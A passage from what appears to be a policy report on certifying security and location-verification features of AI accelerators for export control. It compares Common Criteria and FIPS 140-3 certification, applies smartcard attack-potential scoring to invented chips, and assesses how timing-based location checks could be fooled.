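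An evader who replaced B's firmware could make the signing circuit produce a valid signature on a false reading without extracting the key. This would not contradict B's certificate, because the firmware lay outside the target. A regulator could discover the difference by reading the two security targets, but someone comparing only the labels on an export application would see identical grades. Narrow boundaries cost less to evaluate, which is a legitimate reason to draw them, so B may not have intended to mislead anybody.

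A strict profile closes most of this gap by limiting the vendor's choice of requirements. Under the "exact conformance" that the Dedicated Security Components iTC demands, a security target must include every mandatory requirement and may add only the profile's optional requirements and those that follow from the vendor's own selections. If the profile required genuine firmware, B could not omit that requirement. B also could not meet it by assuming the firmware is genuine, if the profile also fixed the list of permitted assumptions.

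Exact conformance disadvantages vendors with unusually good protection, because they cannot add requirements of their own to earn credit for it. A vendor also could not add a location check to the existing security-component profile on its own. Somebody would first have to write a separate module and get the technical community to accept it for use with the profile.

Even two products that conform exactly to the existing profile can differ in how much software the evaluators had to examine and in whether they can report on the device at all. The profile accepts either a single embedded block, such as a secure enclave processor, or a combination of several hardware components and a software layer, and it makes the dedicated function for reporting measurements to outsiders optional. A better rule for accelerators would require the evaluation target to include every part whose failure could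 change the reported location or the metered total. It would not favour any design, though vendors and laboratories would surely argue about which parts it covers.

### Reusing a certified root of trust

A high-grade evaluation of everything that could affect a location check would take a great deal of work on a chip as large as an accelerator. Composite evaluation, which the smartcard industry developed, divides this work. A chip maker first has its bare chip certified. A software company then puts an operating system on that chip and has the combination certified. The laboratory evaluating the combination relies on a report of the chip's evaluation instead of redoing the work. The report covers the attacks the first laboratory tried and the conditions software must meet for the chip to stay secure. The second laboratory checks that the software meets those conditions, then attacks the combination.

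An accelerator vendor could do the same with its root of trust. It could have a small block certified once at AVA_VAN.5 and put it in several generations of GPU, and evaluators would then concentrate on how each new GPU uses the block. The security-component profile was designed partly for this purpose. It lets vendors reuse the evidence in any device that contains an identical component, and its assurance requirements include a specification of the component's interface for composite evaluations.

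The savings are limited because the blocks must be identical. An accelerator vendor usually receives a root of trust as a circuit description and turns it into a physical layout for its own manufacturing process. Chips built from the same description in different processes differ physically and may respond differently to probing or induced faults. A vendor could reuse the evidence about the block's logic, but the laboratory would have to repeat many of the physical tests for each process. A shared open design such as Caliptra would therefore save several vendors some of the work, mostly in evaluating the logic.

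The first certificate also does not cover the connections between the block and the rest of the accelerator, including the path by which firmware measurements reach the block and any test or debug access left over from manufacturing. If the GPU can send the block a false measurement, the block will sign it. A regulator should therefore not accept a certified root of trust as a certified location check, though it would be a good foundation for one.

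### Which countries accept a certificate

Vendors sell across borders and would not want a separate evaluation in every country. About thirty countries, including the United States, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept one another's certificates within limits. If a product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes under the arrangement's rules, members accept the assurance requirements in that profile, which can go up to those of EAL4. For other products, they accept assurance requirements only up to EAL2. Only some members may issue certificates.

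These limits suit ordinary commercial products better than accelerators held by an evader. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, so the arrangement would not oblige a member to recognise the AVA_VAN.5 part of another member's certificate. Recognition also covers only the evaluation, and doesn't require any agency to buy the product or, for the Bureau of Industry and Security, to treat the feature as adequate for export control. China is not a member, which would matter under a treaty that relied on certificates.

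European governments went further under an agreement known as SOG-IS, recognising one another's certificates up to EAL4 in general and above that in two technical fields: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes (tamper-resistant enclosures). They accepted higher levels in those fields because they had judged that the participating agencies and laboratories could attack products to a comparable standard. An accelerator as a whole belongs to neither field, although the root of trust inside it resembles a smartcard chip.

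For its members, the EU has since replaced these national schemes with EUCC, a single scheme based on Common Criteria that has applied since 27 February 2025. Certificates are valid throughout the Union and come at two levels. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Two accelerators certified as "high" could therefore have been tested against attackers of quite different ability, so a regulator would have to check the AVA_VAN grade.

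EUCC generally allows the top two grades only for products in listed technical fields or under listed protection profiles, and exceptions need special approval. This is sensible because AVA_VAN.5 means little if laboratories disagree about how a highly capable attacker would approach a product. But it also means the EU would need an agreed method for attacking accelerators, or a listed profile, before vendors could routinely obtain the certificates a regulator would most want. EUCC recognizes certificates from outside the EU only if the issuing country has an agreement with the Union.

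### FIPS 140-3 and its four levels

FIPS 140 applies to cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptographic functions inside a defined boundary. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the programme. Accredited laboratories test modules, the agencies review the reports, and modules that pass receive a validation certificate. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels, which cover areas including operator authentication, key handling and physical security. The physical requirements for hardware are roughly as follows.

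| Level | Physical security of a hardware module |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components; no special protection against opening |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and visible evidence such as a broken seal or damaged coating if someone tampers with it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating that is likely to damage the module if someone removes it; the module erases its secrets if someone opens a cover; protection against, or testing under, abnormal voltage and temperature |
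| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction with immediate erasure or, for a single chip, a coating that resists removal and solvents; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced faults |

A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any applicable area. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which shows modules under review, includes an Apple entry marked "SL2/PHY3", presumably for Level 2 overall with Level 3 physical security. Someone who compared only overall levels would miss that this module has a higher level of physical security than one at Level 2 in every area.

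These levels protect someone on the owner's side. Tamper evidence at Level 2 helps a government department that checks the seal when a device comes back from repair, but it does nothing against a smuggler whose chips nobody will inspect. Levels 3 and 4 obstruct an owner who opens the module, but vendors designed the more elaborate measures at these levels largely for separate security appliances, and an accelerator with liquid cooling and stacked memory would be awkward to enclose in the same way.

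FIPS 140 testing also differs from a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis. FIPS laboratories check cryptographic algorithms against known answers and follow a published list of test requirements. At the higher levels they physically attack coatings and enclosures, but only to check whether the module meets the listed criteria. They do not have to look for new ways to obtain the key or estimate how much effort one would take. An attacker could therefore obtain the key from a module that passed every test, by using a weakness the list omits.

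The fixed list in FIPS 140-3 makes vendors easier to compare, because the results depend less on the skill of a particular laboratory. The two systems also differ less than they seem to at the bottom of the Common Criteria scale, where AVA_VAN.1 requires little beyond checking for published flaws. For governance features, it might make sense to use FIPS 140-3 to show that a chip's cryptography is sound and a high AVA_VAN grade to show that the chip resists attacks by its owner.

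A FIPS certificate gives limited assurance. In the consolidated certificate for November 2025, NIST (2025) described the four levels as qualitative and stated that the agencies had performed no reliability test and gave no warranty. A product that uses a validated module may carry a compliance label only while it continues to use the validated version.

The module can also be a very small part of a product. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a test laboratory's certificate list, shows separate Level 1 certificates from August 2026 for Qualcomm's random number generator and its main encryption engine. Two vendors could therefore both truthfully claim that their chips contain a validated module, even if a laboratory tested a random number generator in one chip and a key store in the other. FIPS 140-3 has no equivalent of a protection profile that would require vendors to validate the same part.

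### What accelerator vendors have had certified

The main deadline for moving from the previous version, FIPS 140-2, passed in 2026. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a page from a security vendor, new US federal purchases have needed an active FIPS 140-3 certificate since 21 September, while existing systems may keep using recently validated FIPS 140-2 modules. By late November, every module on NIST's lists of pending work was being tested to FIPS 140-3.

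Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 validation, certificate number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on it. In atsec's list, certificates 5445 and 5461 are dated 28 July and 5 August 2026, so Nvidia's was probably issued around then. Corsec's notice names the whole GPU but does not identify which circuits and firmware lie inside the module's boundary. The module may be only part of the GPU, since other vendors on NIST's lists, including Samsung and Kioxia, have submitted what they call a "sub-chip". The validation is evidence that some part of the H100 does its cryptography properly, but not that its location checks work, and Level 2 does not require the chip to keep its key from an owner who opens it.

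A second Nvidia module may have followed. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks changes in NIST's lists, shows the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" entering the process on 21 August 2026 and moving to review on 16 September. Vera is the server processor that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin accelerators, so the module is probably not part of the GPU. By 26 November it was no longer among the 173 modules displayed on NIST's list. It could have passed, left the process, or been one of eight entries that NIST does not display.

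Nvidia also has a Common Criteria certificate, from the Dutch scheme, for software it sells for vehicles. The assurance components listed in sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* match the EAL4 package, which includes AVA_VAN.3, plus a procedure for correcting flaws. The certificate does not cover a data-centre chip, but Nvidia has taken a product through an evaluation in which the laboratory reads source code, and that experience would be useful if a regulator adopted a profile for accelerators.

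AMD's public FIPS work concerns products other than Instinct, its line of data-centre accelerators. atsec lists a Level 1 certificate for the cryptographic coprocessor in "Phoenix2", a PC processor, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* from February 2026 includes similar coprocessors for later PC chips. NIST's *IUT List*, which names modules still at laboratories, had only one AMD entry on 28 November, for Versal, a family of adaptable chips.

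Intel, Google and Amazon are in a similar position. All three have several modules on the two lists, including storage encryption engines, security modules for key management and cryptography for PC processors, but the names of their Gaudi, TPU and Trainium accelerators do not appear in any displayed entry. Some Intel and Google entries have the same module names, which suggests a shared design and so possibly shared flaws. The lists are an imperfect guide to which certifications vendors hold, since they cover only pending work and NIST takes no detailed information about modules still at a laboratory.

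The one validated accelerator, the H100, is also poorly supported by the governance features now on offer. Fleet Intelligence has no integrity check for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and reports only unsigned readings from it. Blackwell and Rubin chips sign their measurements, but neither list shows a GPU from either generation awaiting validation. A regulator comparing Nvidia's current chips with AMD's would therefore not have certificates of the same kind, covering the same part, from both vendors.

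## Scoring attacks: the smartcard method applied to AI chips

The AVA_VAN grades depend on a points score, the attack potential, which roughly measures how hard an attack is. Smartcard laboratories have developed this score in great detail because their attackers, like an evader, can own the device they attack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules for EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It adapted them from the smartcard community's text, SOG-IS's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA's web page for the method, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), has listed version 2 as the applicable one since December 2025.

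### Two phases and six factors

A laboratory rates each attack in two phases. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds against the product. It produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of using the script against another copy of the product. Laboratories assume that a different attacker does this with the whole script. ENISA acknowledges that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

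Six factors contribute points:

- Elapsed time is how long an attacker would need, which may be longer than the laboratory spent. Evaluators seldom attack a product for more than three months, and they may rate an attack at over four months only if their measurements support the estimate.
- Expertise runs from a layman to a proficient attacker, who can follow an existing procedure, and an expert, who can devise new attacks or operate tools that take long training. "Multiple expert" means that the attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware.
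- Knowledge of the product depends on how closely the vendor guards the information the attacker needs. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know "critical+" information.
- Access to samples is the number of copies the attacker needs, including any that the attack destroys.
- Equipment depends mainly on purchase price. Tools costing up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and anything dearer is bespoke.
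- Open samples are special copies that let the laboratory switch off some protections or work with a known secret. They save the laboratory time, so the attack earns points for how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one. The laboratory also works out a score for the attack without them, and normally the lower score stands.

| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
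|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0; under a day 1; under a week 2; under a month 3; over a month 5; over four months 6 | Under an hour 0; under a day 3; under a week 4; under a month 6; over a month 8; over four months 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple expert 7 | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple expert 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; critical+ 9 | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 3; critical 5; critical+ not practical |
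| Access to samples | Under 10 copies 0; under 30 copies 1; under 100 copies 2; over 100 copies 3 | Under 10 copies 0; under 30 copies 2; under 100 copies 4; over 100 copies 6 |
| Equipment | None 0; standard 1; specialised 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | None 0; standard 2; specialised 4; bespoke 6; multiple bespoke 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 | Does not apply |

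The laboratory adds the points for both phases, and the total shows which attackers the product resists:

| Total | The product resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 or more | High attack potential |

For several factors, a laboratory can also rate an attack "not practical", meaning that it would be of no use to an attacker. This rating puts the attack in the top range regardless of its points on the other factors.

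The table gives repeated work some extra weight. A task that takes three weeks earns 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation. But identification alone can contribute up to 41 points, so a product can reach the top range even if the attack takes no effort to repeat. Under the rules, if the attacker obtains a secret key that every copy shares, exploitation earns no points, because the script already contains the key.

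### Keeping scores consistent between laboratories

Many of these ratings depend on judgement. If one laboratory thinks that an attack needs an expert in both phases and another thinks that a proficient attacker could carry it out, their totals differ by five points. The ranges from basic to moderate are only four to six points wide, so this disagreement could move a product by a grade.

Ratings are checked mainly through discussion. The laboratory has to justify each rating in its evaluation report, the vendor can challenge it, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. Laboratories must also rate the attack as if an outsider had carried it out. Otherwise an experienced laboratory that can reuse procedures from earlier work would give lower scores than a beginner.

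An expert group, the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), informs individual rating decisions. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a presentation given on the group's behalf by Merle, the technical manager of a French test laboratory, lists comparable results between laboratories among the group's aims. Members rated standard attacks together to give laboratories reference points for rating others. Eurosmart's page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes the group as industry-led, with members from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users, and lists a director from STMicroelectronics, a smartcard chip maker. Vendors know the attack tools and their prices well, but they also benefit from high scores, so the group needs its certification bodies and laboratories to challenge scores that seem too high.

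The group's work contributes to a published list of attack types that laboratories must at least consider. The list only outlines the attacks, but laboratories can ask certification bodies for detailed descriptions and rated examples. For each product, the laboratory and the certification body agree on which attacks apply, and ENISA encourages laboratories to look for others.

Experts revise both the list and the points as attacks improve. Merle's presentation introduced the "multiple expert" and "multiple bespoke" levels and the open-samples factor. The current table also has a step for fewer than 30 samples and gives 9 points for critical open samples, up from 6. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the effort of inventing it earns points only until a date set by the certification body and harmonised under the EUCC scheme. The same attack on the same chip can therefore score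 fewer points a few years later.

Laboratories also have to put similar effort into searching for attacks, since one that stops early will find fewer. ENISA's guideline for AVA_VAN.5 is about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a laboratory that departs from it has to explain why. For tamper-resistant enclosures, SOG-IS's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* sets the minimum equipment and skills a laboratory needs, because the general rules were not detailed enough to ensure credible results from every laboratory.

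These measures make agreement more likely, but a regulator could check it directly by having two laboratories score the same attacks on the same accelerator without seeing each other's work. It would probably need to, because accelerators appear to have no attack list or rated examples of their own. There are precedents for building them. PSA Certified (2024), a certification programme for chips in connected devices, has published rating rules for roots of trust that use similar factors. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, has formed a group to write a catalogue of hardware and software attacks and a way of rating them, as its chair describes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026).

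### Two accelerators that both score 31

X and Y are two invented accelerators. X protects its location check and meter with well-guarded firmware. Finding a way past it takes experts in several fields, more than a month of work, confidential design files, dozens of chips and several kinds of bespoke equipment. The result is a program that a technician with an ordinary PC can run on any X in under an hour.

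Y signs its reports with a key that is unique to each chip and stored in a small, enclosed processor. One expert, using public information and one bespoke machine, needs somewhat more than a month to learn how to extract the key, and then about three weeks for each further chip.

| Factor | X: identification | X: exploitation | Y: identification | Y: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under an hour: 0 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
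| Expertise | Multiple expert: 7 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 100: 2 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke: 7 | Standard: 2 | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | – | Not needed: 0 | – |
| Phase total | 27 | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | | 31 | | 31 |

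Both chips resist an attacker with high potential, so both could earn AVA_VAN.5. They loosely follow two metering designs that Ansari compares. One adapts the performance counters that chips already have, and the other adds an enclosed "guarantee processor" to supervise the chip. He considers the counters the weaker choice against a determined attacker, because vendors built them for debugging and firmware can access them. X's vendor would have to protect its firmware unusually well to earn 27 points. An enclosed processor is easier to harden physically, but it is a single point of failure.

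Suppose a smuggling ring diverts 10,000 of each chip. With X, the ring needs at most 10,000 technician-hours, which ten people could complete in about six months. With Y, it needs 30,000 weeks of expert work, or about 600 expert-years.

With some invented prices, we can work out the one-off and per-chip costs in the evader's cost model. Suppose finding the attack costs $10 million for X and $500,000 for Y, a technician's hour costs $100, and an expert's year costs $250,000. Defeating 10,000 X chips then costs $11 million, or $1,100 each. Defeating 10,000 Y chips costs $150.5 million, or about $15,000 each, before buying more machines. To finish in a year with one machine per expert, the ring would need 600 machines at more than €200,000 apiece, which adds at least €12,000 per chip. The total cost of defeating each Y chip would be nearly the price of a $30,000 chip. Working in shifts would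 reduce the number of machines but not the number of experts. According to ENISA, only a small number of experienced people operate bespoke equipment, so the ring might not find enough experts even if it had the money to hire them.

The comparison reverses when the evader has few chips. An evader with 100 chips would pay about $10 million to defeat X and $2 million to defeat Y. On these figures, ignoring the extra machines, the costs are equal at about 640 chips. An evaluator cannot tell from a total of 31 where that point lies or which chip is cheaper to defeat on either side of it.

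### Reporting the two phases separately

A certificate could instead list X as 27 for identification and 4 for exploitation, and Y as 15 and 16. Laboratories already calculate both numbers, so this would require little extra testing. An export agency could then express its separate minimums for finding and applying an attack in points, perhaps 16 for exploitation and fewer for identification.

Adding the phases together makes more sense for smartcards than for many other chips. O'Donoghue points out that smartcards often protect a symmetric key (one that both sides of an exchange hold) shared by many cards, so losing it once is catastrophic for the whole class. In many other chips, each device has its own identity, so losing one key breaks only one device, and the catastrophic case is an attack that scales to many devices. He adds that people apply the smartcard method to products it was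 never meant for because few other accepted methods exist.

A regulator would have to ask explicitly for the two phases to be scored separately. An accelerator as a whole falls outside the EU's smartcard field, so a laboratory would start from the general Common Criteria table, which combines the phases into one set of points, as O'Donoghue's comparison shows.

Laboratories should report the lowest exploitation score among all the attacks they find, as well as the lowest total. Reporting two numbers only for the lowest-scoring attack, which normally sets the grade, could miss another attack that is easier to repeat. Suppose that Y also had a firmware flaw worth 30 points to find and 2 to exploit. Its total of 32 is higher than the key extraction's 31, so the certificate would still describe the key extraction, even though the flaw would be far more useful to someone with 10,000 chips.

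Exploitation scores are also less certain than they look, because evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out. For accelerators, they should repeat the attack on several more chips. The time bands are too coarse as well. An attack that takes 50 minutes per chip and one that takes a second both score 0 points for time, but repeating the first 10,000 times takes about 8,300 hours and the second under three. The report should give the labour, machine time and number of ruined chips for each further success in ordinary units beside the points.

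### Sample prices, packages, power and cooling

Smartcards are cheap, so an attack that uses nine or fewer gets 0 points for samples. Nine accelerators at $30,000 each cost $270,000, more than a machine that would earn 5 points as bespoke equipment. An attack that ruins eight accelerators for every one it unlocks would get the same 0 points for samples as one that ruins none, although the evader would pay for nine chips to use one. The limit for "not practical" is even less suitable, because for a large production run the rules set it at 500 samples in the exploitation phase. That many accelerators would cost $15 million, which no smuggler would spend to unlock one. The sample bands should depend on the ratio of the value of the chips consumed to the value of the chips unlocked.

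High prices also make testing harder. A laboratory that used 90 accelerators would need $2.7 million worth of chips. Vendors could reduce this cost by supplying chips they had rejected for faults in the computing circuits, as long as the root of trust still worked.

An accelerator's package is much more complicated than a smartcard's. The smartcard rules allow extra points for a package that obstructs attackers, provided the vendor includes it in the evaluated product. In ENISA's examples, the same attack on the same vulnerable chip scores 18 with an ordinary package, 21 with one package stacked on another, and 24 with two tightly connected chips glued together. An accelerator with chiplets (several smaller dies in one package) and stacked memory might therefore earn a few points that a smartcard wouldn't. But in the common "2.5D" arrangement, the memory stacks sit beside the processor, not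 on top of it, and may obstruct an attacker less than the glued chips do. ENISA warns that methods for rating packages are less mature than those for other attacks.

Size, power and manufacturing process affect the scores, but nobody has measured these effects well. A smartcard chip is small and uses little power, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and may contain 80 billion transistors. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not tested existing tamper protections extensively on chips like these, and suggest starting with programmable chips if vendors won't cooperate. Petrie argues that circuit features below 7 nanometres are too small for the most common circuit-editing tools. This would push an attack into the more expensive equipment levels. Evaluators face the same difficulty, so if they fail to break a modern accelerator with smartcard-era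 tools, they may have shown only that they need better tools. The protection from small features may not last, since O'Gara and colleagues report that the instruments for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper.

Cooling limits the defences a vendor can add. A tamper-resistant enclosure around an accelerator has to let out far more heat than one around a payment terminal, without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure can also prevent repairs, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms could interrupt training. If a vendor did enclose the whole device, a laboratory could score attacks with a related method, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which may fit better than the smartcard rules.

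Software also matters more for AI chips than for smartcards. O'Donoghue observes that the smartcard method concentrates on physical attacks because smartcard software is not complex. Accelerators run much more firmware, and they are part of connected systems that vendors can patch regularly. A patch could end the attack on X if the evader had to install it. His group is also considering how AI agents affect the time needed to find software flaws. If agents make the search much faster, scores that depend on months of expert analysis will fall, which affects X more than Y.

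Revoking keys could help the regulator. ENISA gives the example of a card whose individual keys are cancelled within days of its owner reporting it lost, which makes a week-long attack impractical. An evader won't report a smuggled chip, but a regulator could cancel the key of any chip that missed its checks for a week. Extracting Y's key takes the chip out of service for three weeks, so under that rule the key would be cancelled before the attack finished. Honest data centres also take chips offline for repairs, so they would need a way to get keys restored that is closed to evaders.

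### Keys in several parts, and the attacks vendors exclude

A smartcard usually keeps its secrets in one chip, but an accelerator sits in a server with a processor and memory from other companies, and a remote verifier may depend on keys in more than one of them. Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data while a GPU works on it, relies on protected virtual machines on the server's processor as its trust anchor, according to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek. A location check signed by the GPU alone could avoid this dependence. Otherwise, the GPU's root of trust could score high while the processor scored much lower, and the evader would attack the processor. Laboratories therefore need to score the whole path from the measurement to the verifier. O'Donoghue lists attacks with several parts among those the smartcard method hardly considers.

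AMD and Intel do not claim that their processors resist an owner with physical access. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD stated that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting virtual machines, and that it planned no mitigation. Intel (2025) likewise said that new research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel explains in its guidance that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against attacks in which someone with direct access to the hardware obtains attestation keys. Academic findings from 2025, covered by SecurityWeek, suggest that low-cost physical access to a server could undermine attestation.

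These exclusions suit a cloud customer who trusts the data-centre operator, but not a regulator who suspects the operator. The statements concern AMD's and Intel's server processors, so a regulator would need an equally plain statement about each accelerator the two companies sell. Exclusions also affect the score, because a laboratory rates only attacks that the security target covers. If X's and Y's vendors excluded physical access, the laboratories would have no reason to score the extraction of Y's key, and Y's results would omit the 16 points for exploitation.

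## Testing whether location checks can be fooled

An attack score describes how hard it is to break a chip's protections, but a location check also relies on the network between the chip and the landmark servers. An evader may be able to mislead the servers without opening any hardware. A regulator comparing vendors therefore also needs to test the whole check by having someone try to pass it with a chip in the wrong place.

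### From a timed reply to a distance

Most proposals rely on delay, because no signal travels faster than light. A basic check has five steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, as in any attestation.
4. The server subtracts the fastest time in which the chip could have answered, and converts the remaining time into a maximum distance.
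5. Other landmark servers do the same. Each one gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

The maximum distance d from one landmark is

d = v × (R − s) / 2

R is the measured round-trip time, s is the fastest possible answering time, and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal travels there and back, each millisecond of R − s allows a distance of at most 100 km.

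*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example using real delays between data centres. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way delay between them is about 4.7 ms, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way delay is about 24 ms and the radius grows to 4,848 km. That circle covers both China and Japan, so the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in China, but the slow reply doesn't show that it is there.

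Even the good result sets only a loose limit on distance. The calculated maximum is more than twice the actual distance between Tokyo and Osaka, which is about 400 km, because cables don't run straight and the equipment along them adds delay.

The chip can also do the timing itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the chip could then report only that it is in an allowed area, without revealing its position to the landmark. But the regulator would have to trust the chip's clock as well as its key, so a laboratory would have one more part to attack.

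### How answering time changes the result

Two vendors can use the same protocol and provide very different protection. Suppose a permitted data centre is 200 km by cable from a landmark, so a round trip takes the signal 2 ms, and ordinary network delays add at most 1 ms. Vendor C's chip always answers in 1 ms. Vendor D's chip normally takes 6 ms, but an evader who modified the software around it could get an answer in 1 ms.

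To let honest owners pass, the regulator has to accept replies within 4 ms from C's chips and within 9 ms from D's. An evader with a direct cable could be up to 300 km from the landmark with a chip from C, and up to 800 km away with a chip from D. The extra 500 km comes from the 5 ms of uncertainty about D's answering time. By IAPS's figures, Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, and Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao.

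Chip design could easily cause differences like this. An unsigned, undated proposal that shares its title with the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that most accelerators can't run the protocol themselves, so the server's main processor has to relay their signed messages. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a supplier whose security processors run their own networking software and could take part directly. Response times will probably vary more when replies pass through a busy main processor.

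The unsigned proposal suggests sending about 20 pings and keeping the fastest, which removes most of the random variation. This doesn't solve D's problem, because D's chip takes 6 ms every time and the uncertainty is about how quickly a modified chip could answer. A laboratory would have to try to make the chip answer faster, and the regulator would have to use the laboratory's fastest time as s.

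If v is based on signal speed in fibre, an evader could beat the limit by using radio or laser links through air or space, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms. IAPS considers using the vacuum speed of light instead, which nobody can beat. But it estimates from moderate experimentation that the check would then quite often, perhaps more than half the time, fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are. The Tokyo chip would not be cleared, because its circle would grow to about 1,400 km and include Shanghai.

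### Where the key answers and where the chip computes

A valid reply shows that the chip's key is within a certain distance, but the regulator wants to know where the chip does its computing. The key and the processor can be in different places if somebody copies the key or separates the answering component from the processor.

One remedy is to make the reply depend on work that only the accelerator could do in time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) evaluates several tests of this general kind, including one that checks whether data is held in the GPU's own memory. The tests work without trusted firmware, but they give statistical signs of activity rather than proof of location.

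Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. The unsigned proposal acknowledges that a company in a restricted country could rent chips over the internet from a data centre in a permitted one, and that stopping this would require other measures.

### Added delay, faster paths, false landmarks and copied keys

Delaying a chip's replies is the simplest deception, since anyone who controls its network connection can do it. IAPS cites 2010 experiments in which researchers used added delay to move a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The researchers were attacking methods that calculate a most likely position. Delay is much less useful against the formula above, because it can only enlarge the circle, and a regulator who sets a fixed time limit can reject any late reply.

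Without a fixed limit on reply time, a regulator would find it hard to judge whether a slow reply is suspicious. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, suggests that if the chip's estimated location covers an implausibly large region, perhaps the whole globe, that could serve as a warning. But honest traffic can also be very slow. IAPS found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than the roughly 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

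A faster network path makes a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS estimates that leasing a private fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a line from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Shared among 10,000 chips, that is $0.78 to $11.70 per chip a month, far below the cost of any physical attack.

How much the evader gains depends on how the landmarks convert time into distance. Under the unsigned proposal, landmarks would ping one another and fit a curve that covers about 95% of the observed delays. Those delays include the detours and congestion of the ordinary internet, which a direct private line avoids. A signal on such a line could therefore travel farther in a given time than the curve predicts, though no faster than the limit of 100 km per millisecond. IAPS found no published calculation of how far such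 lines could shift a location estimate, so this is one of the first things a comparative test should measure.

An evader who takes over landmark servers can make them report false times. IAPS cites a 2021 result in which an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Putting landmarks inside a country narrows the area where a chip there could be, but it also makes the servers easier for that country's agents to reach.

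A copied key removes the distance limit. Network tests can't measure how hard the key is to copy, because replies made with a copied key would look perfect, so the regulator has to rely on the exploitation score for that.

### Measurements on real accelerators

The best public measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented an Nvidia B200 and timed connections to its host from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes with registered locations. One of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. The nearest probe's round trip took 0.79 ms, which alone put the machine within 79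 km of that probe.

They got weaker results elsewhere. For an older V100, 167 probes gave a position within 270 km of the declared site and again ruled out all 11 false locations. On a host in Sofia, where they used 30 landmarks and measured in the other direction, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It ruled out 9 of the 11 false locations, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik.

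These experiments are good evidence that timing works on ordinary networks, but little evidence of how hard it is to fool. The false locations were only points on a map, and nobody tried to make a machine in one place look as if it were in another. Most of these points were very far from the machine's real location, and ruling out Sydney for a machine in Sofia is much easier than telling Kaliningrad from Gdansk. The probes also timed the host's network connection, so the results don't include the time a GPU would need to sign a challenge.

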